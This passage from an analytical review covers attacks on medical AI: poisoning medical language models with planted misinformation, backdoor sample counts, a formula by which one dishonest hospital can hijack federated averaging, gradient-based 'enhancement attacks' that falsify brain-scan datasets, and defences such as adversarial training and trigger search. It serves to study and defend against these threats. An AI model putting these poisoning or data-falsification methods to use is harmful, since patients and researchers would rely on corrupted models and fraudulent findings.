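
### False medical statements in a language model's training text

Anyone who can publish on the web may be able to influence a language model. Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon at NYU Langone who studies this risk, told the medical centre that language models "heavily rely on unverified training data". In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025), he and his colleagues simulated an attack by planting medical misinformation in a model's training text.

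According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, which summarises the study, the misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data. Harmful answers to prompts designed to elicit them rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests stayed the same. The effect is much smaller than that of the backdoors above, but this kind of attack needs no secret trigger, and an ordinary question about the subject may be enough to bring out the false claim.

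The result shows that a low percentage of poisoned text offers little protection. But 0.001% of a 100-billion-word collection is still a million words, so the result does not show that a handful of false web pages would be enough.

Alber and colleagues also built a filter that compares the model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers. Its F1 score, which combines this figure with the percentage of alarms that were correct, was 85.7%, so roughly one alarm in five was false. The filter can work without anyone finding the poisoned text, but it can only check claims about relationships in the graph.

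### Are a few hundred samples enough?

In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Farhad Abtahi and three colleagues make the stronger claim that an attacker needs only 100 to 500 poisoned samples, however large the dataset, and that such attacks typically succeed at least 60% of the time. The paper's eight scenarios are hypothetical, but these figures come from published experiments, mostly outside medicine.

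| Type of model | Poisoned samples | Success rate | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained to follow instructions | 250–500 | 60–80% | Standard text datasets |
| Language model trained on human feedback | 100–250 | 60–75% | Simulated feedback |
| Convolutional network | 100–500 | 70–95% | Everyday photographs and some medical images |
| Vision transformer | 200–400 | 65–85% | Standard image datasets |
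| Language model trained jointly by several institutions | 250 | At least 60% | A simulation with one dishonest participant |
| Agent that learns from rewards, for example to schedule operations | 150–300 | 65–80% | Simulated environments |

Two rows are hard to trace to an experiment. For vision transformers, Abtahi and colleagues cite *Trojaning attack on neural networks*, a 2018 paper, although vision transformers became known only in 2020. For joint training, they cite *Poisoning language models during instruction tuning* (2023), whose title concerns a different subject. The table also refers to ten more references in an appendix without linking them to particular rows.

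The main evidence that dataset size doesn't matter comes from a 2025 paper on language models by Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning attacks on LLMs require a near-constant number of poison samples*. Abtahi and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments they cite tested models with up to 13 billion parameters, and that much larger models need further testing.

They explain the result by counting exposures. If training passes over the data three to five times, 250 poisoned samples give the model 750 to 1,250 chances to learn the trigger, regardless of the number of clean samples. The weighted-sum model partly supports this explanation, because clean images never push the trigger's weight back down. But many training procedures shrink all the weights slightly at every step, so the trigger's weight shrinks more between poisoned samples when the dataset is larger.

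The argument fails when the trigger also occurs in clean data. In Abtahi and colleagues' opening scenario, about 250 poisoned images among a million make a radiology model miss early lung cancers in certain demographic groups. The trigger here is membership of the group, and the clean data contain many correctly labelled cancers from that group. If there are 5,000 of them, 250 similar but mislabelled images make up less than 5% of the total, and the model's score for such cancers would be about 0.95. Specially crafted images might do more damage, but experiments with artificial triggers don't show that they would.

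The medical experiments also don't establish whether an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned examples or a fixed share of the training data. In Chang and colleagues' heart-trace data, 5% of the recordings is at most 426 and 1% is at most 85, so their results are compatible with a minimum of a few hundred poisoned recordings. A proper test would keep the number of poisoned recordings fixed while increasing the number of clean ones.

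Abtahi and colleagues used their own judgement, rather than experiments, to estimate how long an attack would go unnoticed. Their estimates range from three months for a scheduling agent to five years for a system that allocates organs. In one summary, however, they list a delay of 6 to 12 months among the empirical findings.

### When hospitals train a model together

In each round of federated learning, the hospitals train the current model on their own patients' records and send the resulting parameter changes to a server, which averages them. The other participants can't check a hospital's records because they never see them. A dishonest hospital can poison its own data or make up the parameter changes it sends.

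With plain averaging, one such hospital can move the result as far as it likes. If N hospitals send changes u₁ to u_N and the last one wants the average to be v, it sends

u_N = N · v − (u₁ + … + u_(N−1)).

A malicious hospital doesn't need to know the other hospitals' changes exactly, because a large enough number outweighs them in the average. Suppose four honest hospitals propose changing a parameter by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and a fifth sends −10. The average is −1.8, although every honest hospital proposed an increase.

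Robust averaging limits this. The server can take the median of the five numbers or discard the highest and lowest before averaging, both of which give 0.2 here. Another approach compares whole updates and keeps those closest to the others. But the honest hospitals' average was 0.25, so the dishonest hospital has still shifted the result slightly, and it can do this for millions of parameters in every round. It can also send less extreme numbers that look like an honest update.

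Ay and colleagues list robust averaging as a mature defence, whereas Abtahi and colleagues call it inadequate against sophisticated attackers. These ratings are compatible because Ay and colleagues rate each defence under stated assumptions and do not claim complete protection. Robust averaging stops a crude attack but may not stop one designed to evade it.

Robust averaging may also discard legitimate changes from honest participants, such as a hospital whose changes are unusual because it treats many patients with a rare cancer. It can conflict with secure aggregation, a privacy technique that shows the server only the sum of the changes, because the server needs the individual changes to compute a median.

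Chang and colleagues tested a backdoor under plain averaging with 100 simulated participants, each holding some of the heart traces. When 20 dishonest participants poisoned 40% of their data, the model labelled 60.3% of triggered recordings as atrial fibrillation. When they poisoned only 10%, it mislabelled 22.8%. Clean accuracy was 70.2% without an attack and fell by up to ten points in some attacks, which the other hospitals might well notice. At least a fifth of the participants were dishonest in every test, so the experiment doesn't show what a single dishonest site could do. The dishonest participants poisoned their data but did not make up their updates.

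### Finding and removing the poison

Developers can screen the data before training. For medical images, Abtahi and colleagues recommend a method that computes the network's features for all samples with the same label and finds the direction in which they vary most. Poisoned samples share an extra feature, the trigger, so they often lie at one end of that direction. The method may miss poisoned samples if there are few of them or the trigger is faint. It may also remove samples from patients with unusual disease, which the model most needs to learn from.

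Feng and colleagues recommend checking downloaded data and models by comparing each file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, with the one its publisher gives. This reveals whether someone altered the file after the publisher computed the hash, but it doesn't help if the original was poisoned. They suggest the hash function SHA1, but a newer one such as SHA-256 would be safer, because researchers have been able to make two different files with the same SHA1 hash since 2017.

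A developer who has only the finished model can search it for triggers. Neural Cleanse, one of the defences that Jin and colleagues describe, looks for the smallest pattern that pushes images towards each label. If one label needs a much smaller pattern than the others, it may be the target of a backdoor, and the pattern may be a rough copy of the trigger. The method has little to compare when a model has only two labels, such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". A small pattern also doesn't prove that a model was poisoned, since unpoisoned models have universal perturbations and accidental shortcuts too.

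Jin and colleagues tested three defences against the white-square trigger in MedCLIP. Distorting the images before classification lowered the attack's success rate only from 99.8% to 98.1%. A detector trained on 100 pairs of clean and backdoored classifiers was right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. PatchGuard, which masks suspicious parts of the image's features, guaranteed a correct answer on only 8.5% of images and reduced accuracy on clean images to 36.9%. The test put PatchGuard at a slight disadvantage, because the method works best with networks whose features each depend on a small part of the image.

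Developers can also train a suspect model further on trusted data. In the weighted-sum model, trusted images don't contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't directly reduce its weight. The backdoor may fade as other parameters change, but Abtahi and colleagues cite research on backdoors designed to survive further training. If the developers have found the trigger, they can reduce its weight by adding it to correctly labelled images and training on those. Training a new model from scratch on trusted data is more reliable, if the hospital has enough of it.

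Differential privacy, which protects against membership inference, also limits how much a poisoned record can influence the model. Ay and colleagues rate it as only a partial defence against a dishonest participant in joint training. Its guarantee weakens quickly as the number of poisoned records grows, because the factor e^ε for one record becomes e^(kε) for k records. At ε = 1, ten records raise the factor to about 22,000, so the guarantee is useless against a few hundred.

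Abtahi and colleagues propose running several different models and investigating cases where they disagree, especially if the disagreements cluster in one group of patients. They say nobody has validated this for detecting poisoning, and they don't know how many false alarms it would cause. The method would fail if the models shared the same poisoned data or foundation model, since they could all make the same mistake.

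Abtahi and colleagues also claim that privacy law makes poisoned data harder to detect. In one scenario, an attacker pays 200 to 500 people to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe invented symptoms, for a total of $20,000 to $200,000. Software writes the visits into the patients' records, and the health system later trains its models on them. No single record looks wrong, so finding the pattern requires comparing many patients' visits. They argue that American and European privacy rules restrict such comparisons and that hospitals avoid making them for fear of breaking the rules.

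This is a plausible account of how cautious hospitals behave, but the legal obstacle is smaller than it first appears. Abtahi and colleagues themselves say that both sets of rules allow hospitals to process data for health care operations and legitimate security purposes, and they describe the difficulties as operational hurdles that hospitals can overcome. Many checks also don't require comparing patients' visits. For example, a hospital can search a model for triggers, or compare its training images with the originals in its own archive.

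## Altered research data that make a model look better than it is

In an enhancement attack, a researcher can alter a whole dataset, including the test samples, before publishing it, whereas a poisoning attacker usually controls a small part of somebody else's training data.

### Following the gradient the other way

An evasion attack changes an input in the direction that raises the model's loss. The method that Rosenblatt and colleagues published in 2023 lowers the loss instead, and does so for every sample in the dataset:

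1. Divide the samples into equal groups and set one group aside.
2. Train a model on the remaining groups.
3. For each sample x in the group set aside, compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the sample's features, scaled to a length of 1. Replace x with x − λg, where λ is the size of the step.
4. Set the next group aside and repeat, until the method has altered every sample once.

If the model separates patients from healthy people with a weighted sum of the features, the gradient points along the list of weights, w. The method therefore adds a multiple of w to each patient's features and subtracts it from each healthy person's.

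A model may memorise its training samples, so the method alters only samples that the current model has not seen. The models from different rounds share most of their training samples and therefore have similar weights. As a result, all the patients' data shift in nearly the same direction and the healthy people's data shift in the opposite one, which gives any new model an easy pattern to learn. Rosenblatt and colleagues found it best to apply all the changes at the end for models based on weighted sums, but for neural networks it worked better to apply them along the way, so that later models trained on partly altered data.

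### Brain scans that seem to reveal a diagnosis

The team tried this on functional MRI scans, which record changes in brain activity over time. The public dataset covered 245 people, of whom 117 had no diagnosis, 46 had schizophrenia, 44 had bipolar disorder and 38 had ADHD. Software divided each brain into 268 regions and measured how closely the activity in each pair of regions rose and fell together. This gave each person 268 × 267 / 2 = 35,778 features, which together are called a functional connectome.

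Two linear models (logistic regression and a linear support vector machine) and a small neural network were used to tell the four groups apart. On the original data, all three were right about 50% of the time, barely better than the 48% a model would get by always predicting "no diagnosis". On the altered data, they were right 99% of the time. The correlation between the original and altered features was above 0.99, out of a maximum of 1.

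Rosenblatt and colleagues evaluated the altered data as an honest recipient would. They retuned the two linear models and used cross-validation, which tests each model only on people outside its training set. Data altered using one kind of model also raised the accuracy of the other two, so a sceptical reader who switched models would still find the false pattern.

They also ran smaller tests with another dataset and with BrainNetCNN, a deeper network designed for connectomes.

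| Task | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 245 people | BrainNetCNN | 41.10% | 79.31% |
| Self-reported sex, 1,126 people | Support vector machine | 79.40% | 100% |
| Self-reported sex, 1,126 people | Logistic regression | 79.13% | 100% |
| Self-reported sex, 1,126 people | Small neural network | 76.47% | 99.91% |

They do not report how closely the altered data matched the originals in these tests.

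### Why such small changes are enough

A simplified dataset shows how the features can stay almost the same while the accuracy becomes almost perfect. Suppose that the 35,778 features are independent, that each has a variance of 1, and that two groups of people do not differ at all. The attacker picks a direction in which every feature changes by the same amount, some up and some down. Moving a person 10 standard deviations in that direction changes each feature by only

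10 / √35,778 ≈ 0.053.

The correlation between the original and altered values is 1/√(1 + 0.053²), or about 0.999. If the attacker moves one group 10 standard deviations in one direction and the other group 10 in the opposite direction, their averages end up 20 standard deviations apart. People within each group still vary by only one standard deviation along that direction, so the groups practically never overlap.

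To separate the two groups, a model must first estimate the direction in which the attacker moved them, and chance differences in thousands of features make that harder. With 245 people, a simple classifier that compares the groups' averages makes estimation errors that reduce the distance from each average to the cutoff from 10 standard deviations to about 6, but it still classifies almost everyone correctly. If the attacker had moved each group by only 3 standard deviations, the same classifier would be right about three times in four.

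A correlation of 0.99 is therefore a weak sign that nobody has tampered with the data. Under the same assumptions, an attacker could move each group by 27 standard deviations and still keep that correlation, compared with only 1.4 in a dataset with 100 features. Real brain connections are not independent, which may help the attacker further, because people vary very little in some combinations of connections and a smaller shift in those would separate the groups.

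Rosenblatt and colleagues infer from the high correlation that another researcher would not notice the changes, but they did not ask anyone to look for them. A crude version of the attack might well be detectable. In the simplified dataset, a plot of the classifier's scores would show two clusters with a gap between them, whereas real psychiatric groups tend to overlap. An attacker could avoid the gap by shifting people's data by different amounts or by settling for a believable accuracy.

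### Making one method beat another

Many papers in this field propose a new method and compare it with older ones, so a researcher or a start-up may care less about high accuracy than about beating a rival. The basic attack doesn't give them that advantage because it improves the results of every model, including the rival's.

Let g₁ be the gradient for the model that the attacker wants to favour and g₂ the gradient for its rival. The attacker removes from g₁ whatever part of it points along g₂:

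g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂.

This is a projection. If g₁ is (3, 4) and g₂ is (1, 0), then g₁′ is (0, 4). A small step against g₁′ lowers the first model's loss and leaves the second model's loss unchanged.

The protection is incomplete, because whoever receives the data will train the rival model again, and it may then learn the new pattern too. The full method therefore has a second term:

x′ = x − λ(g₁′ − ηg₂′).

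Here g₂′ is g₂ without the part that points along g₁. The term moves the sample in the direction that raises the rival's loss, and η sets the strength of that move.

On the diagnosis data, where the three models had performed equally well, the attack put the neural network as much as 17 percentage points ahead of the two linear models. The altered data still had a correlation of 0.99 with the original data. In one run that targeted logistic regression, the neural network reached 77.0%, logistic regression 62.3% and the support vector machine 61.8%. The attack also held back the support vector machine, which it had not targeted, because the two linear models are so alike.

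In that run η was zero, so the projection alone produced the gap. The losing methods also improved on their original 50%, which could make the fraud more convincing, because every method would appear to work on the data and the new one would appear to work best.

The attack can also make either of two models look better on the same scans. When Rosenblatt and colleagues used it to favour BrainNetCNN over a small neural network, BrainNetCNN reached 85.43% accuracy and the small network 52.33%. When they favoured the small network, it reached 99.27% and BrainNetCNN 80.16%. They did not try to favour one method over several different ones at once, as most comparisons of methods would require.

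### Predicting a score

The group's earlier study, *Connectome-based machine learning models are vulnerable to subtle data manipulations* (*Patterns*, 2023), concerned regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a category. That attack needed no gradient. The attacker adds to the features a pattern that is correlated with the outcome. In its simplest form, this could mean adding a little more of one fixed pattern to the data of people with higher test scores.

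The study used four open datasets. The original and altered data had a correlation of 0.99, and the changes did not affect other analyses of the data. The study also tested noise designed to make models fail, and concluded that someone could get any model performance they wanted by making hard-to-notice changes to connectomes.

Wu, Li and colleagues, including Scheinost, point out in their review *The Challenges and Prospects of Brain-based Prediction of Behavior* that an attacker can also design the changes so that models learn relationships between brain and behaviour that the original data did not contain. Neuroscientists often study a model's weights to find out which connections matter for, say, attention, and with an altered dataset they would be studying a made-up pattern.

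### Leakage, the accidental counterpart

Honest researchers also publish accuracies that are too high. The usual reason is data leakage, in which information about the test samples gets into the model's training. Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues measured its effect in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* (2024). They predicted age, attention problems and scores on a reasoning test from connectomes, first correctly and then with various mistakes. The table gives the correlation between predicted and true values in a dataset of roughly 400 to 600 young people.

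| Analysis | Attention problems | Reasoning | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Features chosen using everyone, including the test group | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| A fifth of the participants duplicated | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.84 |

The first mistake, which is easy to make, is to choose the model's connections using everyone's data, including the test participants'. The models used only the 5% of connections most closely related to the outcome. Among 500 people, thousands of connections with no real relationship to attention problems will still correlate slightly with them by chance, and the top 5% of these correlations will exceed about 0.09. If the test participants' data were used to choose the connections, the same chance correlations hold among those participants, and a model that adds up many of these connections seems to predict the outcome.

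Leakage distorted results most where the true relationship was weakest. Choosing features using everyone's data, including the test group's, mattered least in the largest dataset, which had almost 8,000 children, because chance correlations shrink as the number of people grows. Some mistakes, such as putting members of one family in both the training and test groups, made little difference. Adjusting for background variables using the training and test data together even lowered the measured performance.

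An enhancement attack can be thought of as leakage built into the data, since it uses each person's diagnosis to alter that person's features in both the training and test groups. But leakage usually comes from a mistake in the analysis, so someone who has the code can find the mistake and remove the false accuracy by repeating the work correctly with the same data. After an enhancement attack, a correct analysis of the altered data still produces the false accuracy.

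Leakage is also common. Rosenblatt and colleagues cite a review that identified 329 affected papers in 17 fields, and another that found possible leakage in ten of 57 brain-imaging studies. They also describe a prominent 2017 article on predicting suicidal thoughts in young people. Its model had no predictive power once other researchers removed the leakage from its feature selection. The article had 254 citations, and its journal has since retracted it. When a striking result fails to hold up, an honest mistake of this kind is a much more likely explanation than an attack.

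### Raw data and version histories

An enhancement attack is easier to expose if the raw scans are public along with the code and processed data. Rosenblatt and colleagues altered the processed data, which were lists of 35,778 connections. Another team with the raw scans and the processing code could recompute those lists and compare them with the published ones.

A careful attacker would therefore have to alter the scans themselves. Rosenblatt and colleagues think this might work less well, though they have not tried it. The changes would have to survive several processing steps, including smoothing and the reduction of each brain to 268 regions, and still shift the connections in the intended direction.

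The demonstration used a public dataset, so anyone could compare an altered copy with the original. The attack would work better for a researcher with newly collected data that nobody else has. Because access to raw brain scans is often restricted, such a researcher would have an acceptable reason to release only the processed version.

Provenance tracking records where each file came from and every later change. Rosenblatt and colleagues suggest DataLad, a program that does this for research data, but they point out that someone could alter the data before tracking begins. The record would then start with the altered files and show no tampering. To prevent this, tracking would have to start when the scanner saves the file, or someone outside the research team would have to keep the first copy.

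### Replication, and how to rig it

The most reliable check is for a different team to test the claim on people whose data the original researcher never handled, because a pattern that exists only in the altered files will not appear in the new data.

Testing a model on a few new participants can expose a large exaggeration. If a model is claimed to recognise diagnoses with 99% accuracy but does no better than a coin toss, it will get about ten of 20 new participants right instead of all or nearly all. A small exaggeration takes many more participants to detect, so a cautious cheat would exaggerate only slightly. For example, distinguishing a true accuracy of 50% from a claimed 60% takes about 200 people at the usual 80% power and 5% significance level.

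A failed replication does not prove fraud, because models built on unaltered data also become less accurate when tested on new people and scanners. Wu and colleagues mention two studies in which accuracy dropped on outside groups of about 1,000 people. They conclude that an enhancement attack can be confirmed only by examining the raw data and processing code. They also note that predictions of behaviour in large samples usually have correlations of only 0.2 to 0.4 with the true values, so near-perfect accuracy should be examined more closely.

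A dishonest researcher can also prepare for an external test if they know which data it will use. The first version of the 2023 paper, *Enhancement attacks in biomedical machine learning*, contains an experiment on this that the final version omits. The attacker downloads a public dataset made by others, leaves it untouched, and alters only their own training data so that models trained on it do well on the public data. The problem has two levels:

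minimise L(outside data, w*) over δ, where w* minimises L(training data + δ, w) over w.

The inner problem is ordinary training, which finds the parameters w* that best fit the training data altered by δ. The outer problem searches for alterations that make those parameters work well on the outside data. To solve the outer problem, the attacker has to compute how a small change to one training sample would shift the retrained model's parameters, and how that shift would affect the outside loss.

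Researchers trained models to predict self-reported sex from the connectomes of 506 people and tested them on 100 people from another study. They altered at most 50 of the training samples, starting with those the model was least sure about. Accuracy on the 100 people rose from about 60% to between 80% and 100%, depending on the model. The altered training data correlated with the original data at 0.985 or higher, and accuracy within the training dataset did not change, so neither measure would have revealed the changes.

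The result weakens the case for the usual form of external validation, in which researchers choose a public dataset themselves. It threatens replication with new participants much less, because the attack had access to all the outside samples and the team measured its success on those same samples. The attack also became less effective as the outside group grew. With up to 100 altered training samples, a support vector machine reached 98.3% on 100 outside people but 81.5% on 800. This suggests that part of the gain came from fitting those particular people. A test on other people from the same outside study would have shown how much, but the paper does not describe one.

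### Has anyone done it?

Wu and colleagues knew of no enhancement attacks in brain-based prediction and no practical defence against them. They add that the field has few replication studies, which might reveal such attacks. Rosenblatt and colleagues suggest adapting defences against adversarial attacks, such as transforming the inputs, but expect these defences to work less well against someone who controls the whole dataset.

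Some scientists do falsify other kinds of data. *Enhancement attacks in biomedical machine learning* cites an investigation that found signs of deliberate manipulation in the biological images of about 2% of the papers it examined. But a dishonest modeller has easier options than computing gradients. Wu and colleagues describe leaving out participants whom the model gets wrong. If a model is right about 60 people out of 100, dropping half of the 40 errors raises its accuracy to 75%. Every remaining scan is genuine, so a comparison with the raw files would expose the manipulation only if it showed that people were missing.

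Even obvious faults in shared data can go unnoticed. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* describes a collection of face photographs used to train a published model for detecting strokes early. George Clooney, Angelina Jolie and Daniel Craig each appear in it more than once, often in the same picture. There is no suggestion that anyone altered the photographs to improve a model's accuracy. But a journal that publishes work based on such a collection is unlikely to notice a change of 0.05 standard deviations in a table of brain connections.

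## Training models to resist attack, and proofs of robustness

Adversarial training is the most widely used defence against evasion attacks. Ordinary training looks for parameters that give a low loss on the images as they are, whereas adversarial training looks for parameters that give a low loss on the worst version of each image that the perturbation budget allows. Dong and colleagues write the task as a minimum over a maximum:

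minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε ].

The average runs over the training images, and the expression in brackets is the attacker's problem.

The software approximates the maximum with PGD. For each batch of images, it attacks the current model, keeps the correct labels and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the attacked images. It then has to compute new perturbations for the next batch, because the model has changed and the old ones may no longer raise the loss the most.

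Adversarial training with ten steps of PGD takes about eleven times as long as ordinary training, because the attack needs ten gradient calculations and updating the parameters needs one more. Training on one-step attacks is faster, but the resulting model may resist only one-step attacks.

### Why resistance can cost accuracy

In the weighted-sum model, an attacker can move the score by at most the budget times the total size of the weights. Adversarial training therefore amounts to ordinary training with every score first shifted that far in the wrong direction, which penalises large numbers of small weights.

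Suppose a pixel is on average three brightness steps lighter in sick patients' images than in healthy patients', and an attacker can change it by up to two steps. The attacker can darken it in the sick patients' images and lighten it in the healthy patients', turning a difference of +3 into −1. The pixel then indicates the wrong diagnosis, so a model trained to resist the attack does better to ignore it. But thousands of such faint differences may together support an accurate diagnosis on unaltered images. Larger changes make more of these differences unusable, so training a model to resist them tends to reduce its accuracy more.

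### Kidney and stomach cancer

In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) trained a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer to tell three types of kidney cancer apart on tissue slides. They trained the models on slides from 897 patients in the TCGA collection and tested them on slides from 249 patients in Aachen. They repeated the experiment with two types of stomach cancer, using 191 patients for training and 249 patients from Bern for testing.

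They attacked the test images with PGD at three small budgets and used the largest budget to adversarially train the convolutional network. The table gives the AUROC for each patient's slide, averaged over five repetitions.

| Model | No attack | Budget 0.00025 | Budget 0.00075 | Budget 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney, convolutional | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| Kidney, convolutional, adversarially trained | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
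| Kidney, transformer | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| Kidney, transformer, adversarially trained | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |
| Stomach, convolutional | 0.782 | 0.380 | 0.029 | 0.000 |
| Stomach, convolutional, adversarially trained | 0.754 | 0.731 | 0.679 | 0.595 |
| Stomach, transformer, adversarially trained | 0.737 | 0.724 | 0.699 | 0.657 |

On the kidney slides, adversarial training almost completely protected the convolutional network and hardly affected its performance on unaltered images. The results were much weaker on the stomach slides, where the AUROC rose from 0.000 to 0.595, which isn't much better than guessing. The stomach model was trained on about a fifth as many patients and performed worse from the start, and either could explain the difference.

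The team also tried dual batch normalisation, which keeps separate internal scaling statistics for clean and attacked images. Dong and colleagues cite an earlier study in which this method avoided the usual loss of accuracy on clean images. On the kidney slides, the method gave no extra protection, and its AUROC on clean images was 0.946, slightly lower than with plain adversarial training.

In a study by Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues, a convolutional network adversarially trained only on PGD also resisted four other methods that make small changes to pixel values. AutoAttack's success rate, for example, fell from 49% to 7% at the largest of the three perturbation budgets. Adversarial training didn't help against a sixth method, AdvDrop, which removes fine detail from the image. At AdvDrop's middle setting, its success rate rose from 68% to 76% against the convolutional network and from 45%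 to 64% against the transformer. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues conclude that adversarial training requires precise knowledge of the attack, but their results suggest that the developer only has to guess what kind of change the attacker will make and how large it will be, not which algorithm the attacker will use.

### Should hospitals prefer transformers?

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues recommend vision transformers for pathology because the transformer they tested resisted attack without special training. On single kidney tiles, PGD at a budget of 0.0015 succeeded 50% of the time against the convolutional network and 14% against the transformer. A larger convolutional network pre-trained on more images was about as easy to attack as the first, so size and pre-training alone probably don't explain the transformer's advantage.

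Their summary describes transformers as "orders of magnitude more robust", which is too strong. At the three small budgets, the success rates of the pixel-based attacks differed between the two models by a factor of three to ten. At a budget of 0.1, PGD succeeded against 64% of tiles for the convolutional network and 61% for the transformer. Even 64% is low for an attack with full access to the model and such a large budget, which suggests that a better attack would have succeeded more often against both.

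Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues do not state the scale of their budgets, but it can be inferred from a small test. They raised the budget from 0 to 0.5, and one doctor looking for the noise began to notice it at 0.19 for the convolutional network and 0.13 for the transformer. Nobody could see such changes if pixel values ran from 0 to 255, so the values almost certainly run from about 0 to 1. On that scale, the budget of 0.0015 is about 0.4 of a brightness step, too little to survive in an ordinary 8-bit image file.

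The universal pattern of Wang and colleagues was much stronger. They limited it to 20 brightness steps and clipped the altered images to values between 0 and 255, so the limit is 0.078 on a scale of 0 to 1, about 50 times the largest of Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues' small budgets. The seven foundation models they mainly tested were all vision transformers, and the pattern seriously impaired every one. The two studies are consistent, because a transformer can withstand changes of less than half a brightness step and still fail when the changes reach 20 steps.

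Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues consider a budget of 0.1 less relevant in practice because a person might see the noise. But they tested no budgets between 0.0015 and 0.1, a range that includes the 1/255 to 8/255 used in most medical studies. Hasan and colleagues' malaria classifier was also a transformer, and its accuracy fell to 0% under PGD.

Adversarial training also reversed the transformer's advantage on kidney slides, where the convolutional network had a higher AUROC at every attack budget, including zero. On stomach slides, the transformer did better at the two larger budgets. A hospital that can't retrain its model has some reason to prefer a transformer, but robustness is little reason to choose one when adversarial training is possible.

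Wang and colleagues tried to protect their transformers with robustness tokens, extra learned inputs that the model processes alongside the image. They trained a separate set for each model. The tokens hardly changed accuracy on clean images, but accuracy under the universal attack rose only from 12.3% to 14.4% for UNI2-h and fell from 48.7% to 10.0% for Prov-GigaPath.

### Larger budgets on retinas, skin and lungs

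Dong and colleagues tested several forms of adversarial training on an 18-layer convolutional network, using photographs of the retina and of skin. They used a budget of 8/255, about 20 times the largest of the small budgets in the kidney study. The table shows accuracy with two possible diagnoses, both without an attack and under AutoAttack. MART is a variant that gives more weight to training images the model gets wrong, and HAT is designed to lose less accuracy on clean images.

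| Training method | Retina, no attack | Retina, attacked | Skin, no attack | Skin, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.3% | 0.0% | 64.9% | 1.6% |
| Standard adversarial training | 58.8% | 42.1% | 61.2% | 34.8% |
| MART | 55.0% | 49.2% | 61.1% | 32.3% |
| HAT | 62.5% | 20.0% | 68.6% | 22.3% |

The standard method reduced accuracy on clean retinal photographs from 71.3% to 58.8%, although Dong and colleagues call the loss on clean images slight. The lower accuracy would affect every patient, even if no one attacked the model. HAT preserved more accuracy on clean retinal photographs and improved it on clean skin images, but gave much less protection against attacks.

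The model trained with MART on retinal images may be nearly useless, even though its figures look like the best in the table. With two possible answers, a model that ignored the image and always gave the more common one would be right at least half the time, and no attack could change its answer. A model with 55% accuracy before the attack and 49% after it may be doing little more than that. An AUROC for the same models would have shown whether they could still tell diseased eyes from healthy ones.

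For chest X-rays, Dong and colleagues reported an AUROC on clean images of 0.71 with ordinary training and 0.74 after adversarial training at 4/255, so in this case training on attacked images seems to have improved performance on clean images. They suggest that small perturbations work like extra training data. But the protection was modest. The AUROC was 0.52 under attack at 4/255, close to guessing, and 0.30 at 8/255, worse than guessing.

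Adversarial training gave better results for segmentation. For a network that outlines the lungs, it raised the Dice coefficient under attack at 8/255 from 0.35 to 0.89, while lowering it only from 0.988 to 0.981 on clean images. For skin lesions, the Dice coefficient under attack rose from 0.26 to 0.70. Lungs are large and have clear edges, so a network can outline them without relying on the faint patterns that adversarial training discourages.

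Larger networks benefited more from adversarial training. In a retinal test with several disease grades, a large convolutional network kept 41.5% accuracy under attack after standard adversarial training, compared with 24.2% for a small one designed for phones. With ordinary training, both fell to 0% under attack. A developer who chose a small network would therefore probably gain less from adversarial training, even though Ma and colleagues suspected that oversized networks make medical models vulnerable.

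Adversarial training appears most useful against attackers who cannot inspect the model, the kind a hospital is most likely to face. Dong and colleagues computed perturbations on a different network and transferred them to the retina model at 8/255. The attack reduced the model's accuracy to 10.4% with ordinary training, but only from 58.8% to 55.8% with standard adversarial training. An attacker who used an adversarially trained substitute might do better.

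### Foundation models

Few developers have the resources to repeat the pre-training of a foundation model with an attack at every step, so researchers usually add adversarial training during fine-tuning. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a chest X-ray model that matches images to written descriptions in this way, using one large collection, and tested it on three others. The best of three methods gave AUROCs of 0.70, 0.87 and 0.63 on the test collections without an attack, and 0.54, 0.69 and 0.51 under 20-step PGD.

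They conclude that the robustness carries over well to new collections. That seems fair for the second collection, but the results for the first and third are close to chance. They also didn't compare the model with a version that had no adversarial fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much the defence helped.

*SafeMed-R1* (2025) applies the idea to a vision-language model that reasons about medical images. It compares two versions of the same starting model. One learns from clean data by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The other learns from a mixture of clean and attacked data, first through worked examples and then by reinforcement learning. The paper measures accuracy over a range of attack strengths, which gives a fuller picture than testing at a single strength. But only the second version gets worked examples and attacked data, so a higher score would not show which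 of the two was responsible.

The 2025 review *Taming Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Analysis* describes another method, Rectify Adversarial Noise, which adds defences during fine-tuning against attacks on more than one type of input. Wang and colleagues propose training pathology models on universal patterns like theirs, but did not try it.

### Networks that fail in different ways

An alternative is to accept that an attack may succeed and try to show when the model is uncertain. Wiedeman and Wang combined three networks that read heart traces and averaged their answers. Separately trained networks tend to learn similar patterns and fail together, so Wiedeman and Wang used two methods to make the networks differ.

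The first method trains the networks one after another. While training a new network, the software uses linear regression to see how well its features and those of an earlier network predict each other. The quality of the prediction is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (total sum of squares),

which is 1 if one set of features determines the other and 0 if it gives no information. A penalty in the loss rewards a low R². The second method gives the networks different inputs. One receives the whole trace, while the other two receive different parts of its frequency range, so that a perturbation made of fast waves affects some networks more than others.

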